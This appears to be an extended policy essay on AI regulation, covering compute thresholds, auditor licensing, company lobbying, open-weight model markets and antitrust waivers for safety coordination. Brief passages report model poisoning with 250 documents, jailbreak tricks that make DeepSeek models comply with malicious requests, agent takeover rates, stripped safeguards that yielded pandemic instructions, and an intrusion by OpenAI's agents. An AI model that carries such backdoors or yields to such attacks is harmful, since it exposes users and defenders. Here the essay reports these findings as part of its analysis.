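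Under the bill, the largest developers don't have to retain a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with room for a client, so no company would break the law because verifiers do not yet exist. But a single verifier with room for one client would start that one-year period for every company in the top tier. The verification section has no exception for a company that tried to hire a verifier and failed, and the penalty could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million a year.

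The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report every year on the market for licensed verifiers. It would count them, judge whether they could meet demand and look for barriers to new entrants. The first report would be due a year after enactment, early enough to warn of a shortage. The office can only recommend changes, which Congress would have to make. The Under Secretary of Commerce could act sooner by raising the thresholds, which would reduce the number of companies looking for verifiers.

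A shortage of qualified examiners would hurt the middle tier most. The largest companies need both kinds of examiner and can outbid everyone else for the few available, so a company with $1.5 billion in AI spending might be the last to find an auditor. But the July bill would not make that company hold back a model until the audit was done. The bridge in the comparison stays closed until it is inspected, whereas the company could release its model unaudited and risk a fine.

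Licensing auditors restricts their supply, and Anthropic left it out of a rival draft bill that leaked in October. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks leaving it out would be worse. He argues that auditors with no licence to lose would compete to offer the developers who pay them the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Lawmakers may have to accept having fewer auditors to get ones who are willing to fail a customer.

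### What happened after the EU's privacy law

A rule can strengthen large firms without favouring them in its text, and there is good evidence of this from privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, thousands of websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the websites were using about 15% fewer of these companies. They were more likely to drop small ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative share.

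Website owners who feared a fine probably thought large suppliers were safer. Similarly, a European bank choosing between two AI models may prefer the one whose developer has a large legal department and complete documentation, even if the law treats both developers alike.

The comparison is limited in other ways. The GDPR applied to companies of every size that handled personal data in Europe, so small suppliers bore its costs from the first day, whereas a compute threshold leaves out most small developers. The websites also chose among many small suppliers and could drop one in minutes, while only about a dozen developers have trained models above 10^25 FLOP. By the end of 2018, the overall rise in concentration had disappeared, although it persisted among advertising companies, which regulators watched most closely.

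The GDPR is a better guide to the effects of the EU's lower threshold. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $160,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, which many startups and some universities can afford. Above that threshold, even open-source developers need a copyright policy and a summary of their training content. If those two documents cost $100,000 in lawyers' fees and staff time, they would add more than 60% to the cost of the smallest runs covered. Most developers will spend much less, but a fixed cost matters more at this threshold than at any other, so a rise in concentration would probably appear here first.

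### The reply that a threshold spares small firms

Supporters say that a threshold by itself exempts small firms. One backer of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office, said that covering only companies with large research budgets lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Another, in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, praised the bill for focusing on a "handful of companies" and leaving everyone else alone.

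A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because safety cases are expensive to write, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them only for the most advanced models. Developers who can pay to train those models can also afford to write safety cases, and a regulator with few cases can review each one more promptly and thoroughly. The paper cautions that it is unclear whether the number of such developers will remain small.

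The American rules mostly spare smaller companies. A company that never trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has no duties under California's SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. A startup that does cross that threshold is exempt from the most expensive duties in both, though only SB 53 also exempts it from fines. The European rules protect small companies less, because a company becomes responsible for a systemic-risk model at about $16 million of computation, whatever its revenue. Inflection crossed that line as a startup, and Mistral may have too.

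The reply also weakens with time. If the cost of computation keeps halving every two years, a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $160 million in 2026 will cost $40 million in 2030. The FRONTIER Act allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Department to review the thresholds at least every two years and letting it raise but not lower them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the lower threshold for frontier models in Anthropic's draft bill could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to the Russian technology news site iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). That would be a fair objection to a rule based on compute alone. But the framework on which Anthropic based its draft covered only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget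 above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those limits would exclude most startups.

### How companies lined up on three bills

The critics' fifth premise is that the leading companies press for rules that shut out competitors. Altman's call for licences in 2023 gave this claim some support. But in 2024, most of those companies fought SB 1047, a strict threshold bill.

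OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should handle the safety of frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that California should probably pass it.

Small companies opposed the bill as well. In June 2024 more than a hundred founders of AI companies signed a letter organised by the startup investor Y Combinator. They objected that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse of a model, and warned that the shutdown duty could in effect ban open-source development. The August amendments resolved most of the complaint about the shutdown duty. OpenAI also opposed the bill, which is hard to explain if the bill would have protected it from startups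 that build on its rivals' open models.

The companies split differently over SB 53, the lighter 2025 bill. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU's Code or a federal testing agreement as complying with California's rules. Meta set up a California political committee to support candidates who favoured light regulation of AI.

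By 2026 some regulation had become hard to avoid, and the positions of large developers and safety advocates had moved closer together. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both groups supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits without endorsing the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

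### Who signed the July 2026 letter

The companies' interests are easier to see on open weights. According to Willison, Microsoft shepherded the 24 July letter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made it famous with his first post on X.

Nearly all of the first 25 signatories listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) would lose money if open weights disappeared. They include companies that sell the hardware downloaded models run on (Nvidia and Dell), publishers of open weights (Meta, Mistral and Arcee AI), and companies that build products on other people's models, such as Perplexity and Replit. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in startups, also signed.

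OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three companies with the most to gain from fewer open competitors, are missing from that first list. OpenAI was on the longer list that accompanied Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and Google also joined within days, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories wrote that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", which is the main argument for stricter rules, but they opposed prohibition. They asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to treat ordinary distillation as legitimate. They did not mention compute thresholds or any particular bill, so a company could sign the letter and also support the FRONTIER Act, as OpenAI nearly did.

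Fortune (2026) asked whether the leading companies' support for keeping Chinese models available was genuine. That doubt is reasonable in OpenAI's case. In March 2025, OpenAI described the Chinese company DeepSeek as state-controlled in a submission to the White House, and proposed banning Chinese-made models that threaten privacy and security. Sixteen months later it signed a letter against restricting open models. Its president, Greg Brockman, also gave $26 million in January 2026 to a political committee that supports Trump. A donation of that size may have gotten him a hearing, but it isn't evidence of what he asked for, if anything.

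Companies that build products on AI models had a simpler reason to sign. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which sells a tool for writing software, told Fortune that a ban on Chinese open models would set an awful precedent.

### Anthropic's draft and the two meanings of capture

Anthropic's draft bill shows what one leading company asks for when it expects few people to see the proposal. The company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and confirmed its existence on 16 October, after Politico published it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

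The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings, submit to outside evaluation and report incidents. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. The department could ask a federal judge to block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model, and the bill would override parts of the state laws.

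Safety advocates complained angrily that the bill was too weak, not that it would exclude anyone. Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi also quotes, thought that passing it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. Zvi accused Anthropic of protecting its business interests and guarding against political risk at the expense of safety. Bullock, who was milder, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for going further than other leading developers, but considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

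Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft bill translated ideas the company had published in June and took its risk thresholds from California law. He also said that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused. The worry was a practical one, since the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline four months earlier. He promised clearer language on state powers and measures against "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the most lenient evaluator.

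Economists and political scientists use "regulatory capture" to mean either that a company gets rules that raise its competitors' costs or that it gets weak rules for itself. Anthropic's draft looks more like the second kind. Its heaviest duties would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, and it would narrow the government's power over all of them. Overriding state laws also helps a company that sells in every state more than one that sells in only a few.

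The companies' lobbying spending is at best weak evidence for the same conclusion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a non-profit that wants more regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His complaint is the opposite of Andreessen's, though he exaggerates, since POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

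Lobbying totals also combine spending on different issues. Lau and colleagues describe months of lobbying by Huang to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which has nothing to do with thresholds for models. Political donations are larger and just as hard to interpret. According to a journalist whom Zvi quotes, Meta put $65 million into its effort to influence the midterm elections and then took back $25 million. Nobody outside the company knows how far a change of view explains the withdrawal.

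The public record is evidence against the claim that the leading companies jointly pressed for strict thresholds to keep out smaller rivals. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and the bills that large companies have supported since then put most of their costs on large companies. The record does not rule out a subtler strategy, in which a company praises regulation in general, opposes each strict bill and accepts a light one that makes it look responsible. OpenAI's conduct since 2023 fits that strategy, but it also fits a sincere preference for one federal standard, and its public positions are not enough to show which explanation is right.

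Andreessen's theory allows for both sincere supporters and those who stand to profit, and his own side includes both. His firm signed the July letter and invests in companies that would benefit from it. If self-interest is a reason to discount Anthropic's advice on open weights, it is also a reason to discount Nvidia's.

The critics' charge best fits a ban on Chinese open models. Such a ban would remove some of the cheapest competitors to American closed models, and several of the companies that would benefit have asked for action against Chinese developers, citing security or distillation. Some of their complaints may be justified. But a trade ban or a sanction could exclude those competitors without any rule about training compute, so removing the thresholds would not prevent that.

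## Open models and the concentration of power

The critics' fourth premise is that a few firms will control AI unless strong open-weight models remain available. Critics use "concentration" to mean market share, collusion among companies, or political or military power, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Market share, cartels and political power

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. To show that a threshold concentrates the market, critics would need evidence that the index rose after the rule took effect, and by more than rising training costs can explain.

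A cartel is a group of competitors who agree on prices, output or customers instead of competing. Neither high market shares nor a shared opinion proves that one exists. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) described the two companies' common stance, but within days OpenAI signed the industry letter defending open weights. Better evidence would be an agreement, or delays and prices that make no commercial sense without one.

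Political or military power over AI is the ability to decide what other people may do with it. Someone has that power if they can cut users off from a model that has no substitute, or if an army depends on their model. A company with a small market share can have this power if its model is the only one that can do something important.

### Concentration without thresholds

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic led the frontier before the heavier threshold duties existed. They developed 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, which ends before the EU's duties for such models and California's law took effect.

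The cost of building and running models explains much more of the concentration. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027, and companies also need chips to serve their customers. Fortune (2026) put capital spending on AI computing at roughly 2% of GDP a year, or about $600 billion in a $30 trillion American economy. Even the highest compliance cost considered earlier is only 2% of one $1 billion run, so repealing every threshold would barely change who can afford to compete at that level.

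Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also list data and expertise among the obstacles to training a frontier model. They studied sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. The large cloud companies had close ties to the leading model developers. Azure sold OpenAI's models, while Amazon sold Anthropic's and had invested $8 billion in the company.

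Open models make entry easier. Between January and December 2025, the number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85. Most of the newcomers specialised in open models, while the number of closed developers hardly changed. Some newcomers may only have modified models that others trained, but they could do so only because the weights were public.

### Prices and usage

The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, while China's DeepSeek took a clear lead. The EU's and California's threshold rules were both in force throughout those months, but they neither prevented nor caused the decline.

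By October, Chinese developers received about 48% of OpenRouter requests, against 40.3% for the three American companies, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). The American share is higher than in June, but Dawn's June figure may count tokens instead of requests. The weekly numbers also vary a lot. Chinese models on the platform's ranking processed 111 of 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and 166 of 252 trillion the week after.

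Developers choose these models largely because they are cheap. DeepSeek charges 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-A Ilbo. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Any company with servers can host a model whose weights are public, so hosts compete on price until little profit remains. The number of hosting companies on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025.

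*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a March 2026 study of the market for running models, reports that the market's concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal firms to five. It also finds that closed competitors cut their prices after each major open release. The timing alone does not prove that open models caused the cuts, since chips and software were improving too. The study calls the market "self-correcting", which sounds optimistic because 2,086 is still above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

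OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and it attracts developers who compare prices. It leaves out most people who use ChatGPT or a similar app, and everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines, so it also misses some of the use of open models.

### Where the money goes

The leading closed companies look much stronger when measured by revenue. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Frank Nagle summarizes his study with Daniel Yue of 2025 OpenRouter data. Closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, at six times the average price of open ones. These figures are consistent, since 80 units at $6 bring in $480, which is 96% of the total when the other 20 units sell at $1.

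Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could save about $25 billion a year by moving to open models that are as good or better, according to MIT Sloan. The estimate relies on benchmark scores, but customers may be paying for things the scores don't measure, such as reliability, security or a company they can hold responsible for failures. Demirer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from open models' share of tokens, which stayed below 30% in 2025 despite their lower price.

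More recent figures come from Vercel, a cloud company whose gateway passes requests from business software to AI models. According to its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), open-weight models processed 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 36% in July. Their share of spending stayed below 4% until June, then rose to 8.6%.

Anthropic took 65% of July spending on Vercel's gateway with 30% of the tokens. That share of spending alone adds more than 4,200 points to a concentration index. The four largest frontier companies took 89%, down from at least 93% in each of the previous seven months. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so discounts could change these shares. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating one gateway as the whole market.

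The average price per token fell 13.6% in July because customers moved work to cheaper models. If they had kept June's mix of models, the average price would have stayed almost flat. Open models have therefore brought strong competition to routine work, but much less to the expensive tasks that bring in most of the money.

That may be starting to change, although a strong open model can give customers another supplier without saving them money. Vercel credits GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the whole increase in open-weight spending in July. But both cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Kimi K3 offered no clear saving over closed rivals after adjusting for token use and speed.

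An open model can also lower prices without winning any customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains this as a bargaining effect. Suppose a business pays $1 million a year for a closed model. An open model would cost $130,000, switching would cost $300,000, and the business values the closed model's better quality at $400,000. It will switch if the closed model costs more than:

$130,000 + $300,000 + $400,000 = $830,000

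The closed provider has to cut its price by $170,000 to keep the customer, and the open model's market share stays at zero. If a rule removed the open model, the provider could raise its price again unless another closed company undercut it. Looking only at market shares therefore understates how strong the critics' fourth premise is on prices.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in better ones. Stout replies that customers who need frontier abilities will keep paying for them, and that if customers do switch, the extra quality was not worth its price. The evidence so far favours Stout. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, use of both open and closed models grew, and demand for computation did not fall.

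### What publishing weights does not spread

Most open models come from large companies, which can stop releasing them. Dawn reports that Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open models, has stepped back from that position. Chinese developers filled much of the gap. Their models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank.

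American startups would be affected if the supply of open models stopped. In a Y Combinator survey cited by the Atlantic Council, nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. China's draft export licence shows how one government could interrupt that supply. Existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open Chinese models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute. After a year without new open releases, the lag would be 16 to 19 months if closed models kept improving at the same rate.

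Nvidia has a more lasting reason to support open models, because people who run them buy chips. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition with Mistral and other developers in March 2026 to build open frontier models. The coalition gives users another source of open models but also makes them depend on the largest chip designer.

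Running a large model takes expensive hardware. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* estimates that a server with eight A100 chips, enough for a model with 70 billion parameters, costs about $15,000 a month. At DeepSeek's price of 15 cents per million input tokens, the same money buys 100 billion input tokens from a hosted service, so most small users spend less by using one. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, and if each takes one byte, the weights alone fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

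Amodei is therefore right that publishing weights helps companies with many chips. But dozens of hosting companies can offer the same open model, while the developer of a closed model chooses who may sell it. At the end of November, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 100 trillion of OpenRouter's 252 trillion weekly tokens, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). An earlier version accounted for another 13.5 trillion. The two versions together had 45% of the platform's tokens, enough to add about 2,000 points to a concentration index.

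Yet DeepSeek could not have raised the price of that model much. More than 40 hosts were competing to serve it, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, a Turkish technology report, and any of them could have charged less. DeepSeek's power comes from deciding whether to publish the next version.

Having a model's weights also doesn't enable most people to train a successor. Shivam notes that the weights do not necessarily come with the training data, and a new large run still needs chips and experienced staff. Users can adapt the model they have, and the Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. All of them depend on an original run that someone else paid for. If the White House is right that Moonshot copied abilities from an Anthropic model, even one of the strongest open models depended partly on a closed competitor.

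These limits affect how much a threshold could concentrate the market. Mixture-of-experts models compete hardest on price, and their design helps developers stay below both thresholds. A de facto ban above 10^26 FLOP would affect the expensive end of the market, where open models have only begun to attract customers. A ban above 10^25 FLOP would already cover the largest Chinese models and could reduce competition in Europe.

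### The case that restricting access is dangerous

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, a policy meant to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open weights. They argue that it reduces competition and leaves many products dependent on a handful of models, so one flaw can cause failures in many products at once. They add that the policy fails badly if a restricted model leaks, because everyone else has relied on the restriction instead of preparing defences.

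They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the places an attacker would target and making sure society can recover. They assume that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, which would leave time to build those defences. The industry letter that Microsoft hosts similarly argues that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. After the June export controls, Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from everyone because it could not easily screen out foreign users. Fable 5's daily traffic on Vercel's gateway returned to its earlier level after the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it, so many earlier users had apparently not come back.

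In July, when Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models blocked their requests. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute. Because they could download the model, they didn't need anyone's permission to use it to defend the company.

These cases are evidence of political power more than market power. In April 2026 Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in software, a skill with military uses. Two months later the government decided who could use the model's successor. If an equally capable open model had been available, neither Anthropic nor the government could have decided who had access to that ability.

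Open weights do not prevent every shared failure, though. If 40 hosts serve the same DeepSeek model, a flaw in it reaches the customers of all 40. The Manhattan Institute cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents were enough to create a hidden weakness in a model. A buyer can inspect the weights and still miss it. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has planted such a weakness at the state's request.

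Developers of open models also keep some influence over what the models tell people, even though they cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In a US government evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when evaluators ran downloaded copies. Users can retrain a model to remove such a bias, but few will check for one.

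### The case that open release is dangerous

Supporters of restrictions reply that some abilities are dangerous whoever holds them, and that spreading a model that could help a small group start a pandemic would not make the public freer in any useful sense. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. People can remove such safeguards in minutes.

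Yoon's test proves less than it seems to, because an answer may be wrong or useless without laboratory skills, and a determined person might find the same information elsewhere. That is why NTIA asked about marginal risk. But the test illustrates why evaluators need to remove a model's safeguards before testing it.

Safeguards still matter to ordinary users. The same government evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to let an attacker take them over. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted such takeovers at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness was not the cause. A business can protect itself by choosing gpt-oss, although someone planning an attack will still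 use whichever model is easiest to alter.

The disagreement depends on how quickly defenders can benefit from the same models as attackers. In cybersecurity, defenders can use them immediately, as Hugging Face did. Stout adds that cheap local models may be the only economical way to protect billions of devices from phishing and similar attacks. In biology, as Amodei argues, defences take much longer to build, so wide access helps attackers sooner than it helps the public.

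Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against general restrictions and weakest against restricting a specific model that tests show to be dangerous. A compute threshold that only triggers testing can help find such a model and does little to concentrate power. A law that banned open weights above the threshold without testing would concentrate power and also block the open release of many harmless models.

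### Safety cooperation and antitrust law

Companies can also concentrate power by agreeing with each other. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. He wants a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

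AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their models.

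Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Lina Khan, who chaired the commission under Biden, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, also saw no need for one. Kanter said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

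Whether safety cooperation between AI companies raises antitrust problems depends on what they agree to do. If three laboratories tell each other how attackers have been stealing their models, customers lose nothing. In their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the antitrust agencies said that exchanging technical threat information is unlikely to break the law. If the same three laboratories agree not to release stronger models for six months, customers lose six months of competition between them, and the agreement has the form of a cartel even if its purpose is safety.

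*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that laboratories need to cooperate to avoid a race to the bottom, and that fear of antitrust law discourages them. It quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. Keeping that promise could be the safest course and still leave customers with one supplier instead of two. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether an agreement to slow new capabilities needs special protection or falls under ordinary law.

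The leading companies would find it hard to sustain a slowdown for profit while others published strong models. If closed developers paused for six months and open ones did not, open models that trail by four to seven months would roughly catch up. The companies in the agreement would then have a commercial reason to want restrictions on open weights too. Ferguson's worry is most serious where lawmakers both grant an exemption and pass rules that keep outsiders from competing. No threshold now in force does this, and there is no public evidence that the safety talks have covered prices or release dates.

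A law could achieve the same delay without a cartel. If Congress made every developer above a threshold wait 60 days, the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves. Officials would set the terms in public, and a court could review them. The choice between a threshold and a private agreement therefore partly determines who controls the pace, and someone who mainly fears a cartel has a reason to prefer the threshold.

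### The Manhattan Institute's proposal

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed letting AI laboratories claim antitrust protection so that they could cooperate on safety and on stopping distillation. In return, the laboratories would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give the public a steady supply of American open models.

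The Manhattan Institute sees the current supply of American open models as the problem, because companies publish them voluntarily and irregularly. A startup that cannot tell when the next release will come has reason to build on Qwen or DeepSeek instead. The institute wants open models that are strong enough for businesses to use, whereas *Position* (2025) had earlier proposed requiring frontier laboratories to release small analogues of their largest models, mainly so that outsiders could study them.

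That condition is hard to meet, because an American model that trails the frontier by a year would lose to Chinese ones that trail by four to seven months. Companies would therefore have to release models sooner than most would choose. Earlier release would also give competitors more to copy, and more models might fail the safety evaluation. The paper describes only a narrow range of models as strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and harmless to existing firms' intellectual property.

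The trade would answer one of the critics' concerns, since a laboratory could not accept antitrust protection and then keep all its models closed. But the companies in the agreement would supply both the closed models and the open ones meant to compete with them, so they would have an interest in keeping the open ones a little behind. An outside body that set the release schedule and minimum quality for the open models would reduce that problem. So would a rule that withdrew the protection from a company that stopped publishing for any reason other than a failed safety evaluation.
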